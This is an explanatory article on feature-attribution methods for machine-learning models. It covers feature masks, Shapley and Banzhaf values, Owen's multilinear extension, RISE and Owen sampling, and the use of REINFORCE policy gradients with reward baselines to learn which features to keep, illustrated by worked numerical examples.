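# Learned mask distributions for feature attribution, fitted by policy gradient

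## Feature masks and why scoring features means summing over them

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to the output. Many methods hide parts of the input and record how the output changes, and the most thorough ones hide the parts in every possible combination. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so no one can run them all for an image or a page of text.

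Researchers first avoided this sum by averaging over a random sample of the combinations. Later they trained neural networks to set the probability of keeping or hiding each part. One way to train such a network is policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes random choices with high rewards more likely without differentiating the reward. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) built on both steps in a method called Fast EXplanation (FEX).

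### Predictors, features and attributions

The predictor is the model whose output needs explaining. It takes an input x and returns a number f(x), such as the probability that a loan applicant will default. The analyst divides the input into features, such as the columns of a table, the words of a sentence, or the pixels or square patches of an image, and chooses how finely to divide it. For example, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to score single words in film reviews and whole sentences in encyclopedia articles.

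An attribution is a list of scores, one per feature. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example from the Titanic's passenger records. With no details about a passenger, the chance of survival is 32%. For one adult woman travelling third class, the model predicts 67%. Only her sex raises the prediction, while travelling third class lowers it and being an adult lowers it slightly.

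That model is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, so its formula has one term per feature and the scores can be read directly from those terms. A neural network's formula does not split that way. The alternative is to treat the model as a black box, remove features and observe how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 published methods that do this. They show that three choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to record, and how to summarise the results as scores.

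### Masks and a worked example

A feature mask is a string of zeros and ones, one digit per feature. Pan and colleagues use 1 to keep a feature and 0 to remove it, so the mask 110 keeps the first two of three features and removes the third. We write f(m) for the predictor's output on the input after applying the mask m.

Take a predictor with three features, A, B and C. With A and B both absent its output is 0.1, with exactly one of them present it is 0.3, and with both present it is 0.9. C never changes anything, which makes it a null feature. Three features give eight masks:

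| Mask (A, B, C) | Features kept | Output f(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0.1 |
| 001 | C | 0.1 |
| 010 | B | 0.3 |
| 011 | B, C | 0.3 |
| 100 | A | 0.3 |
| 101 | A, C | 0.3 |
| 110 | A, B | 0.9 |
| 111 | A, B, C | 0.9 |

The scoring method that needs the least computation removes each feature separately from the full input. Removing A drops the output from 0.9 to 0.3, so A scores 0.6. B also scores 0.6, and C scores 0. These scores add up to 1.2, but the output rises by only 0.8 between the empty input (0.1) and the full input (0.9). Adding each feature separately to the empty input instead gives A and B scores of 0.2 each and C a score of 0, for a total of 0.4. Neither total matches 0.8 because, as the table shows, A and B together add 0.4 beyond the 0.2 that each adds alone. Removing features separately counts this extra 0.4 in both A's score and B's, while adding them separately leaves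 it out.

Pairs like this are synergistic, meaning that together they are worth more than the sum of their parts. Redundant pairs are worth less together than the sum, and for them one-at-a-time removal can fail completely. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses both terms for training examples that help or duplicate one another. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the problem with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value alone leaves the answer at 1, so by this test both values are irrelevant, which is absurd because they are the only inputs. The effect appears only when both are hidden at once.

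The remedy is to look at every subset of the features. If neither value is known, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the result is 1 is 3/4. Learning the first value raises that chance by 1/4 if the second is hidden, and by nothing if the second is already known. The first value's score is the average of these two changes, 1/8. The second value also gets 1/8, so together they account for the full rise of 1/4.

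The failure also occurs in real forecasting models. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) scored the inputs of forecasting models for weather, electrical transformers and exchange rates, where neighbouring readings often carry much the same information. Scoring inputs one at a time gave these interchangeable inputs too little credit. Scores based on many subsets ranked the inputs more reliably in a deletion test, which removes inputs in order of score and measures how fast the model's performance falls.

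The same treatment works on the three-feature example. Four pairs of masks differ only in whether they keep A. Switching A on adds 0.2 in two of the pairs and 0.6 in the other two, for an average of 0.4. B also gets 0.4, and C gets 0 because it adds nothing in any pair. The three scores add up to 0.8, the whole rise in output. (With equal weights on the masks that is partly luck. Game theory has two standard weightings, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value, and only the second guarantees it.)

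Such a list of scores cannot show that features work together. Kang and colleagues' main illustration is the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", in which the praise depends on the double negative "never fails". Methods that give one score per word mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, which credits the right words but doesn't show that they work as a pair.

### How many masks there are

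A mask either includes or excludes each feature, so N features give 2^N masks. A table with 12 columns has 4,096 masks, few enough for a computer to go through them all. Covert and colleagues even trained a separate model for every subset of the columns in a 12-column census table.

For images, the full sum is too large to compute. A common kind of image classifier cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches, which gives 2^196 masks, or about 10^59. At a billion predictions a second, the sum would take more than 10^42 years. Forecasting models have the same problem. In the weather data set that Zhao and colleagues used, the input is 24 hourly readings of 14 quantities, so scoring each reading separately means summing over 2^336 subsets.

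One-at-a-time removal needs only N masked inputs, one per feature, and this is most of its appeal.

### What it means to remove a feature

Most predictors accept only complete inputs. A loan model will not run if a column is missing from the application, so each removed value needs a replacement. The outputs in the table depend on these replacements, which the example did not specify.

The simplest filler is zero. Other fixed fillers include a grey pixel, the average of the column and, for text, a placeholder token that stands for a missing word. Some image methods blur the region instead, but Covert and colleagues point out that large, smooth objects such as mountains remain recognisable after blurring, so the feature has not really been removed. Other methods fill the gap many times with real values from the data and average the outputs. Marginal sampling draws these values from the data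 at large, regardless of the remaining features, while conditional sampling draws them only from cases consistent with those features and is much harder to do well.

Sometimes the choice hardly matters. Zhao and colleagues filled gaps with the training average and found that this agreed with marginal sampling on their data. But the choice can also matter a great deal. In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) explained one model's price for a house with a floor area of 1,360 square feet. The floor area lowered the price by $97,000 under marginal sampling and by $316,000 under conditional sampling. A likely reason is that small houses tend to be modest in other ways too, and conditional sampling also attributes the effects of those other features to floor area.

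The choice between conditional and marginal sampling depends on what one wants to learn. Covert and colleagues argue for conditional sampling on the grounds that it is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They also concede that it can give a high score to a feature the model doesn't use, just because that feature is correlated with one the model does use. Marginal sampling avoids this, but it feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as a mansion's floor area with a cottage's number of rooms.

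Fixed fillers have problems too. When Covert and colleagues explained a classifier of handwritten digits using zero as the filler, the blank pixels always scored zero because their value was already zero, even though the blank gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9.

Even for a linear model, the ranking of features can depend on the filler. Suppose the output is 2 times the first feature plus 3 times the second, and the input is (3, 1). Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so the first ranks higher. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature in turn, the output changes by 1 on average for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the second ranks higher. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, for linear models, these two fillers make different attribution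 methods score best in a deletion test. Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 methods on a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods again changed with the filler. None of the fillers they tried both removed the information and kept the image similar to those the model was trained on.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". That seems right, and it matters for any method that sums over masks, because the scores can be an artefact of the filler even when the sum is exact. A better way of averaging doesn't fix this, because f(m) already depends on the removal rule.

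### Averages instead of sums

An expectation is an average in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. If p(m) is the probability of drawing mask m, the expected output is

E[f(m)] = Σ p(m) f(m),

with the sum running over all 2^N masks. When the eight masks of the example are equally likely, the expected output is 0.4. Among the four masks that keep A it is 0.6, and among the four that remove A it is 0.2. The difference is 0.4, the score that A got earlier from comparing masks in pairs.

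So a score defined as a sum over all masks can also be written as a difference between two expectations. The same step works for unequal positive weights, because dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities. The weighted sum is then an expectation times that total.

The expectation still runs over every mask, but we can estimate it without evaluating them all. Monte Carlo averaging draws masks at random, runs the predictor on each, and averages the outputs. Its typical error is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by the square root of the number of draws. In the example the standard deviation is 0.3, so 100 random masks give the expected output to within about 0.03, and 10,000 masks to within about 0.003. This formula does not include the number of features, which is why sampling is feasible with 196 patches.

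Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of masks, halving it takes four times as many runs of the predictor. With 100 masks, about half of which keep C, the estimated score of C has a typical error of 0.06 even though its true score is zero. Among 196 patches, many useless ones will therefore look mildly important. Each new input also needs its own sample of masks. Pan and colleagues looked for an alternative to Monte Carlo because it needs so many runs and because the scores depend on the number of samples.

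A random mask can be drawn by flipping one biased coin independently for each feature. Each coin is a Bernoulli variable, which is 1 with probability λ and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is λ. The biases λ = (λ_A, λ_B, λ_C) describe the whole distribution over masks. Fair coins make all eight masks equally likely and give an expected output of 0.4. If the coins for A and B instead come up 1 with probability 0.8, both features stay 64% of the time, exactly one stays 32% of the time and neither stays 4% of the time. The expected output rises to 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.676. Changing λ_C has no effect on the expected output, so a procedure that adjusts the biases to raise it can do so only through λ_A and λ_B, the biases of the features that matter.

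Independent coins need only 196 numbers for 196 patches, whereas an arbitrary distribution would need one for nearly every one of the 10^59 masks. However, no setting of the coins can produce a distribution that keeps patches A and B together half the time and otherwise keeps neither.

Three questions recur in the history of these methods: which masks to average over and how to weight them, how to represent a distribution over so many masks with a manageable number of parameters, and how to fit those parameters when the predictor returns only an output for each mask. Game theorists had worked on the first question since 1953, with players and payoffs in place of features and predictions.

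## Averages over masks drawn from fixed distributions (1953–2018)

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, given what every smaller group would have earned. Here the players are features, and a group's payoff is the output f(m) on the mask that keeps exactly that group. Lloyd Shapley published his rule for dividing the payoff in 1953. John Banzhaf proposed another in the 1960s to measure voters' power in weighted voting, an idea that Lionel Penrose had published in 1946.

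### Two weightings of the same differences

Both rules average a feature's marginal contributions. The marginal contribution of feature i is the output with i minus the output without it, while the mask over the other features stays the same. Write m for a mask over the other N − 1 features, s for the number of features that m keeps, and Δ_i(m) for the marginal contribution. Then

Shapley_i = Σ [s! (N − s − 1)! / N!] Δ_i(m)

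Banzhaf_i = Σ [1 / 2^(N−1)] Δ_i(m)

with both sums running over all 2^(N−1) masks of the other features.

In each formula, the weights are positive and add up to 1, so they form a mask distribution, and the value is an expected marginal contribution under a random mask. For the Banzhaf value, we keep each of the other features independently with probability 1/2. For the Shapley value, we shuffle all the features and keep those that come before i. Feature i is equally likely to be in any position, so s is equally likely to be any number from 0 to N − 1.

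In the three-feature example, the equal-weight scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 are the Banzhaf values. The Shapley values are the same, because A adds 0.2 in the three orderings where it comes before B and 0.6 in the other three.

The two distributions differ greatly when there are many features. For an image of 196 patches, fair coin flips keep between 84 and 111 of the other 195 patches about 95% of the time, while the Shapley distribution produces nearly empty and nearly full masks as often as half-full ones.

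The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) lists four properties of the Shapley value, which Shapley proved is the only rule that has all four. The null-feature property requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the output. Symmetry requires equal scores for features with equal effects, and linearity requires the scores for a sum of two games to equal the sum of their scores. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.

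The Banzhaf value satisfies every Shapley axiom except efficiency. Suppose a predictor with three features outputs 1 when at least two are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature then has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/2, so the Banzhaf values add up to 1.5, although the output only rises from 0 to 1 when all three are present.

Someone who wants to break down a loan model's predicted risk into parts needs the parts to add up, but someone who only wants to rank features doesn't. The choice of rule can change the ranking too. In *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games*, Bian, Rong and colleagues (2021) found that, for one prediction by an income classifier, marital status ranked third by Banzhaf value and fourth by Shapley value.

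### Owen's multilinear extension

In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen connected the two values through a single function. Let independent coins choose the mask, with probability λ_i of keeping feature i. The expected output is

F(λ) = Σ f(m) · Π λ_j · Π (1 − λ_k),

where the first product runs over the features j that m keeps and the second over the features k that it removes. Owen called F the multilinear extension of the game. It agrees with f when every λ_i is 0 or 1, and it is a straight line in each λ_i while the others stay fixed.

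For the example, multiplying out the terms gives

F(λ) = 0.1 + 0.2 λ_A + 0.2 λ_B + 0.4 λ_A λ_B.

λ_C drops out because C is a null feature.

To find the slope of F in λ_i, split the masks into those that keep i and those that remove it:

F(λ) = λ_i E[f(m) | i kept] + (1 − λ_i) E[f(m) | i removed].

Neither average depends on λ_i, so the partial derivative ∂F/∂λ_i is the first average minus the second. Since the coins are independent, the other features follow the same distribution in both averages. The derivative is therefore the expected marginal contribution of i when the other features' coins determine the rest of the mask.

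At λ = 1/2 for every feature, each mask over the other features has probability 1/2^(N−1), so the derivative is the Banzhaf value. (Bian and colleagues show that this is also the first step of a procedure for fitting an independent Bernoulli distribution.)

The Shapley value takes one more step. Give every feature the same keep probability t, which places λ on the main diagonal of the cube of possible probabilities. A mask that keeps s of the other features then has probability t^s (1 − t)^(N−1−s). Integrating this from t = 0 to t = 1 gives s! (N − s − 1)! / N!, exactly the Shapley weight. So

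Shapley_i = ∫ ∂F/∂λ_i (t, …, t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

In the example, A's derivative along the diagonal is 0.2 + 0.4t. At t = 0 it is 0.2, the score from adding A to the empty input, and at t = 1 it is 0.6, the score from removing A from the full input. The Banzhaf value is the derivative at the midpoint, and the Shapley value is its average over the diagonal. Here the derivative is linear in t, so its average equals its value at the midpoint and both values are 0.4. This is why the equal weights happened to give the right total. The derivative is linear whenever features interact only in pairs. In the two-out-of-three predictor it is 2t(1 − t), so the Banzhaf value is 1/2 and the Shapley value is 1/3.

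Other distributions of t give other scores. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) studies this whole family, which game theorists call semivalues. In every semivalue, the weight of a marginal contribution depends only on how many other features the mask keeps.

### RISE

In a photograph of several sheep, an image classifier also detected a cow. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, traced the error to a black sheep by running the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of the picture. RISE scores a pixel by the expected output given that the mask keeps that pixel, E[f(m) | m_i = 1]. It needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs, and it works as follows:

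1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones, with probability 1/2 for each.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending smoothly between neighbouring cells.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position and multiply the picture by it, which darkens the pixels where the mask is low.
4. Run the classifier and record the probability of the class in question.
5. Repeat with new grids. Then add up all the masks, each multiplied by its output, and divide by the number of masks times 1/2.

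Each mask requires one run of the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two standard image classifiers. They chose a coarse grid because flipping pixels independently creates fine speckle, which can change a classifier's output erratically. The grid also reduces the number of possible masks from 2^50,176 to 2^49, not counting the random shift.

The deletion test measures the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, and a smaller area is better. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108. LIME, which fits a linear model to randomly masked inputs, scored 0.122, and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal gradients, scored 0.123. RISE also did best in the reverse test, which inserts pixels into a blurred picture. A third test checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object.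 For VGG16 on a standard set of photographs, it did so 87% of the time with RISE and 80% of the time with the best method that used the network's internals. For ResNet50, RISE scored slightly lower than two such methods.

All three tests use only the ranking of the pixels, and this hides a defect in the scores. With a keep probability of 1/2, the example gives:

| Feature | Average output over masks that keep it | Average output over masks that remove it | Difference |
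|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

RISE uses the first column of averages. (Covert and colleagues note that this is exact only if one ignores the blending, which leaves some pixels partly dimmed.) The null feature C therefore scores 0.4, two thirds of A's score. Splitting F as before gives the RISE score as F(λ) + (1 − λ_i) ∂F/∂λ_i. The first term is the average output over all masks, and it accounts for all of C's score. Every pixel receives this same term, so it doesn't change the ranking, and at keep probability 1/2 RISE ranks features exactly as the Banzhaf value does, apart from sampling noise.

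Subtracting the average over masks without the feature removes this term and restores the null-feature property. It needs no extra runs, because every mask either keeps or removes any given feature. Li and colleagues describe an estimator that does this in one step. If masks keep each feature independently with probability w, the estimator multiplies each output by 1/w when the mask keeps feature i and by −1/(1 − w) when the mask removes it, then averages the results. Its expectation is the weighted Banzhaf value, which equals ∂F/∂λ_i with every keep probability set to w.

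The repaired score still depends on w. At w = 0.8, A scores 0.52 instead of 0.4. Sarpong and Commey list the mask distribution among the choices a study should report with its scores.

### How many masks the averages need

Since Monte Carlo error falls only with the square root of the number of masks, it also pays to make each draw less noisy.

Suppose we estimate C's score, which is truly zero, from 100 masks drawn with fair coins. The one-step estimator multiplies each output by 2 or −2, and its typical error is 0.1. Subtracting 0.4 from every output first reduces the error to 0.06. The expected score stays the same because the multipliers average to zero, so any constant cancels. Li and colleagues' algorithm, Adalina, subtracts a function instead of a constant. It fits the function to the outputs as it samples, using only functions that do not shift the scores.

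They also prove a bound on the number of masks. For outputs between 0 and 1 and fair coins, it implies that about 5,900 masks are enough to bring the root-mean-square error of the scores below 0.1 with 95% certainty, however many features there are. The bound is less useful when there are many features, because the scores shrink as the number of features grows. If 196 patches share a rise of 0.8, the average score is 0.004. With outputs that vary as much as in the example, 8,000 masks leave a typical error of about 0.007 per patch. The same rise shared among the 49 cells of RISE's grid would average 0.016 per cell, which is large enough to stand out from the noise. Even so, Petsiuk and colleagues show failure cases in which background noise remains in the map, and they call the method computationally heavy.

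Another way to reduce the noise is to run the predictor twice for the same mask, once with the feature and once without, and record the difference. For C that difference is always zero, so a single draw gives the exact score. For A it is 0.2 or 0.6, so 100 draws give an error of 0.02, less than half the 0.045 from comparing averages over 100 masks with the constant subtracted. However, scoring every feature this way requires N + 1 runs per mask, one for the mask itself and one for each feature with that feature's digit flipped. With 196 patches, 8,000 runs are enough for only 40 masks.

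### Owen sampling

*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) turned Owen's integral into an algorithm built on these differences. The algorithm steps through evenly spaced keep probabilities q from 0 to 1 and draws two masks at each q, keeping each feature with probability q. It records every feature's marginal contribution for each mask, then averages each feature's contributions.

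A second version, halved Owen sampling, steps q only from 0 to 0.5. It pairs each mask with its complement, which keeps exactly the features the mask removes. The complement of a mask drawn at q follows the distribution for 1 − q, so the complements cover the other half of the range.

Okhrati and Lipani tested both versions of Owen sampling on a small neural network that predicts credit-card defaults from 15 features, few enough to compute the exact Shapley values. They compared them with permutation sampling, which draws random orderings and adds the features one at a time. With 2,000 samples each, the mean squared error averaged over 50 customers was 0.56 millionths for permutation sampling, 0.32 millionths for Owen sampling and 0.12 millionths for the halved version. Owen sampling was also about three times as fast.

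But the experiment gives little evidence about whether the method saves runs. At N + 1 runs per mask, 2,000 masks take 32,000 runs, while evaluating all the masks of 15 features takes only 32,768. The method becomes useful with more features, where full enumeration is impossible. For 196 patches, 2,000 masks would take 394,000 runs, about 50 times as many as RISE used on ResNet50.

Owen sampling is also biased for a finite grid, as Pollmann and Staudacher prove in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (2026). For the two-out-of-three predictor, the expected marginal contributions at probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 are 0, 1/2 and 0. These average to 1/6, while the Shapley value is 1/3. Drawing more masks at those probabilities doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from the spacing of the grid.

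Drawing q at random from the whole interval removes the bias. *DU-Shapley* (2023), a paper on valuing data sets, describes this version as a competing method. Pollmann and Staudacher show that it is equivalent to drawing masks directly with the Shapley weights, so drawing q first has no benefit. In their tests it sometimes did worse than the biased grid, probably because evenly spaced probabilities reduce the noise. They recommend sampling equally from every mask size instead, which removes the bias and keeps most of the benefit of even spacing.

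### Choosing masks by size

Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also control the sizes of the masks. They score how important each feature is to a model overall, rather than to one prediction, so f(m) is the accuracy of a model that they retrain on only the features that m keeps. Every new mask requires a full training run, which makes it far more important to use fewer masks.

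The method places 11 points on the diagonal, or 21 if there are at least 20 features, and computes the two end points exactly. It divides a budget of about five masks per feature among the interior points, with more for those near t = 1/2. At each point it splits the masks into groups by size.

Independent coin flips would give almost all the masks sizes near t(N − 1). To counter this, the fourth step divides the probability of each size by the number of masks of that size, which gives a quantity of the same form as the leverage scores used to sample data for regression. The fifth step normalises the result into a new distribution over sizes, which gives more weight to small masks when t is below 1/2 and to large masks when t is above 1/2. If a size is drawn at least once and has at most 100 masks, the method runs all of them and reuses the results for every feature. The sixth step weights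 the marginal contributions to correct for the altered sampling, and the seventh combines the points with Simpson's rule, a standard formula for approximating integrals.

The correction is incomplete. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected result is a semivalue that gives extra weight to the smallest and largest masks, so it generally differs from the Shapley value. They judge the result by the ranking it produces, using a deletion test that retrains the model after each removal. The score, where higher is better, is the sum of the drops in performance, with less weight on later drops.

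The tests used data on concrete strength (15 features), incomes (11) and crime rates (121), with two models: LightGBM, which combines decision trees, and TabM, a neural network for tabular data.

| Data and model | Exact Shapley: score, time | Leverage-enhanced method: score, time |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, LightGBM | 0.5320, 11.6 min | 0.5319, 15 s |
| Concrete, TabM | 0.4912, 197 min | 0.4925, 4.3 min |
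| Income, LightGBM | 0.0700, 2.9 min | 0.0732, 58 s |
| Income, TabM | 0.0543, 19.1 min | 0.0543, 4.8 min |
| Crime, LightGBM | infeasible | 0.2014, 5.1 min |
| Crime, TabM | infeasible | 0.2409, 28.5 min |

The method needs up to 47 times less computation than the exact calculation, but its advantage over other approximations is less consistent. On the crime data with TabM, it had the best score, but a simple rule that trains only on single features and on the full set reached 0.2319 in about a minute. The exact Shapley ranking came first in only one of the four cases where Liu and colleagues could compute it, so a closer approximation to the Shapley value does not necessarily rank features better.

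### Runs that reveal little

All these methods fix the distribution of masks before running the predictor. In the example, half the runs are redundant, because masks that differ only in C give the same output. On images, the waste can be much greater. Suppose a classifier recognises an object only when ten particular cells of RISE's grid are all visible. If each cell is kept with probability 1/2, all ten are visible in one mask out of 1,024 on average, or about eight of 8,000 masks. The classifier gives the same low output for the rest, which provide almost no information about which cells matter.

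Owen sampling works better because its high keep probabilities leave all ten cells visible in about one mask in eleven. But it then uses a run on every cell, including the 39 that have no effect.

Petsiuk and colleagues left a more intelligent choice of masks to future work. If the coins for the ten important cells came up 1 with probability 0.9 and the others stayed fair, about 35% of the masks would show the object. Nobody knows in advance which coins to change, so a method would have to learn this from the outputs while it runs.

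## Learning which features to keep by policy gradient (1992–2016)

To improve the inclusion probabilities while it runs, a method must raise each one if keeping that feature tends to increase the reward, and lower it if keeping the feature tends to decrease the reward. The reward can be any number computed for a sampled mask, such as the predictor's output f(m). The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the rule for deciding which way to move each probability to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was designing stable nuclear reactors. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived the rule for neural networks and named it REINFORCE.

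Williams studied networks in which a separate biased coin flip sets each unit's output to 1 or 0. After each round, the whole network receives a single number as its reward, with no indication of which units contributed to it. Choosing a feature mask is the same problem, with one coin flip per feature and one reward for the whole mask.

### Deriving the gradient

Let R(m) be the reward for mask m, and let independent coins with probabilities λ_i choose the mask. The aim is to raise the expected reward

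J = E[R(m)] = Σ p(m) R(m).

When the reward is the predictor's output, J is Owen's multilinear extension F.

A gradient step could push λ_i below 0 or above 1. To prevent this, we write λ_i as the sigmoid of a free parameter θ_i, λ_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_i)), which turns any number into a probability. The derivative of λ_i with respect to θ_i is λ_i (1 − λ_i).

1. Only p(m) depends on θ_i, so ∂J/∂θ_i = Σ R(m) ∂p(m)/∂θ_i. This sum still runs over all 2^N masks, and it isn't an expectation, because the derivatives are not probabilities.
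2. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. Replacing ∂p/∂θ_i by p · ∂log p/∂θ_i turns the sum into the expectation E[R(m) · ∂log p(m)/∂θ_i], which we can estimate by drawing masks. Statisticians call the derivative of log p the score (no relation to the scores in an attribution), so this is the score-function estimator.
3. For independent coins, log p(m) has one term per feature: log λ_i if the mask keeps feature i and log(1 − λ_i) if it removes it. The derivative with respect to λ_i is 1/λ_i or −1/(1 − λ_i). Multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid gives 1 − λ_i or −λ_i, and both are equal to m_i − λ_i.

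The result is

∂J/∂θ_i = E[(m_i − λ_i) R(m)].

In practice, the method draws some masks, runs the predictor on each, multiplies each reward by m_i − λ_i, and adds a small multiple of the average product to θ_i. Each run contributes to the update for every feature.

The predictor appears in this formula only through the reward. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* points out that the estimator needs only the function's final value, so the function can be a black box. The estimator works for a decision tree, for a model behind a commercial API, and for a reward that is 1 when the predicted label changes and 0 otherwise. Continuous relaxations, the main alternative, need a differentiable predictor.

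### The gradient as a covariance

Because m_i − λ_i averages to zero, the gradient is the covariance between keeping feature i and the reward. Williams describes the method similarly, saying that each unit in effect measures how changes in its output correlate with changes in the reward, without accounting for how the units affect one another.

The covariance also equals λ_i (1 − λ_i) times the difference between the average reward with feature i and the average reward without it. When the reward is f(m), that difference is ∂F/∂λ_i, so with fair coins the gradient is a quarter of the Banzhaf value. In the three-feature example, the gradient is 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. On average, the first step therefore raises the probabilities of keeping A and B and leaves C's unchanged. Later masks then keep A and B more often, which cannot happen with a fixed distribution.

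The formula has two weaknesses. First, the factor λ_i (1 − λ_i) shrinks as λ_i approaches 0 or 1. At λ_i = 0.99 it is about 25 times smaller than at 1/2, so a coin that has drifted to the wrong end recovers slowly. Second, learning can't start until some mask receives a distinctive reward. For the object that a classifier recognises only when ten particular cells are visible, fair coins still seldom produce a mask that keeps all ten. When they do, the update raises λ_i for those ten cells and for whichever of the other 39 the mask happened to keep.

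### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

A baseline is a number b that one subtracts from the reward before multiplying, like the constant in the one-step estimator of the Banzhaf value. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged for the same reason:

E[(m_i − λ_i)(R(m) − b)] = E[(m_i − λ_i) R(m)] − b · E[m_i − λ_i],

and the last expectation is zero. The argument needs b to be independent of the mask. It may depend on the input or on earlier masks, and each feature may have its own. A baseline that does depend on the mask can ruin the estimate. Setting b to the mask's own reward, for instance, makes every update zero.

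In the three-feature example with fair coins, taking the expected output of 0.4 as the baseline changes the terms for A as follows:

| Features kept, of A and B | Output | Term for A, no baseline | Term for A, baseline 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| A only | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| B only | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| neither | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

The four rows are equally likely, and both columns average 0.1. But the variance falls from 0.0525 to 0.0125.

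The baseline can also affect the final value of λ, the probability that the mask keeps a feature. Suppose a single feature earns a reward of 0.9 when the mask keeps it and 0.3 when the mask removes it. Without a baseline, both rewards are positive, so each update makes the drawn outcome more likely, and an unlucky run of removals can push λ close to 0. Williams compares this to a biased random walk that can end at the inferior choice. With any baseline between 0.3 and 0.9, every draw pushes λ upwards, because keeping the feature earns more than the baseline and removing it earns less.

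Williams had no theoretical basis for preferring one baseline to another, though in experiments an adaptive one based on past rewards greatly sped up learning. The average reward is the intuitive choice, and Richard Sutton had proposed it in 1984. In 1990 Peter Dayan worked out the baseline with the least variance for a choice between two options, a result that Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, rederive. For one coin in a mask it is

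b_i = (1 − λ_i) · (average reward with feature i) + λ_i · (average reward without it).

The best baseline weights the average reward for each option by the probability of the other option. At λ_i = 1/2 the weights are equal, so the best baseline is the overall average reward. Away from 1/2 the two can differ widely. If the coins for A and B each come up 1 with probability 0.8, the average reward is 0.676, while the best baseline for A is 0.364. The variance of A's estimate is 0.0239 with no baseline, 0.0182 with the average reward and 0.0027 with the best baseline. The average reward, though the popular choice, removes less than a quarter of the variance in this example.

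*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the average reward is the best constant baseline only if the reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of the score. For a fair coin, the score is always 1/2 or −1/2, so its size is constant and the condition holds. For a coin with λ = 0.8, the score is 0.2 when the mask keeps the feature and −0.8 when it removes it. The rarer outcome, removal, therefore has far more influence, and the baseline should be closer to the reward for removal than the average reward is.

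Dayan's formula contains the two averages whose difference determines the gradient, so anyone who knew them would not need to estimate the gradient. Williams notes that this baseline is harder to estimate than the average reward, and that Dayan's simulations showed only a slight gain in speed.

### How noisy the estimate is with many features

Each feature's update contains the random effects of all the others. To see how much noise this adds, suppose that N features have equal effects that simply add up, so that a mask earns a times the number of features it keeps, and let all the coins be fair. The average reward is aN/2. With that as the baseline, one mask gives feature i the estimate

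(m_i − 1/2)(R − aN/2) = a (m_i − 1/2)² + a Σ (m_i − 1/2)(m_j − 1/2),

where the sum runs over the other N − 1 features. The first term is always a/4, which is the true gradient. Each term in the sum is a/4 or −a/4 with equal probability. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to (N − 1) a²/16.

The squared signal-to-noise ratio is the squared gradient divided by the variance of the estimate. Here it is a²/16 divided by (N − 1) a²/16, or

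1 / (N − 1).

Averaging over K masks multiplies this by K. An image of 196 patches therefore needs 195 masks for the typical error to be as small as the gradient.

Without a baseline, the estimate has an extra term, (aN/2)(m_i − 1/2), which equals aN/4 or −aN/4. This term adds N² a²/16 to the variance, for a total of (N² + N − 1) a²/16. With 196 patches, that is 198 times the variance with the baseline, so reaching the same ratio takes about 38,600 masks. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives a consistent rule, that the variance grows with the square of the number of terms in the reward. Subtracting the average reward makes the variance grow linearly instead of quadratically.

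The number of masks needed depends on how many features influence the reward, because null features add no noise to the other features' estimates. If only ten of the 196 patches had an effect, nine masks would be enough for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 on those ten.

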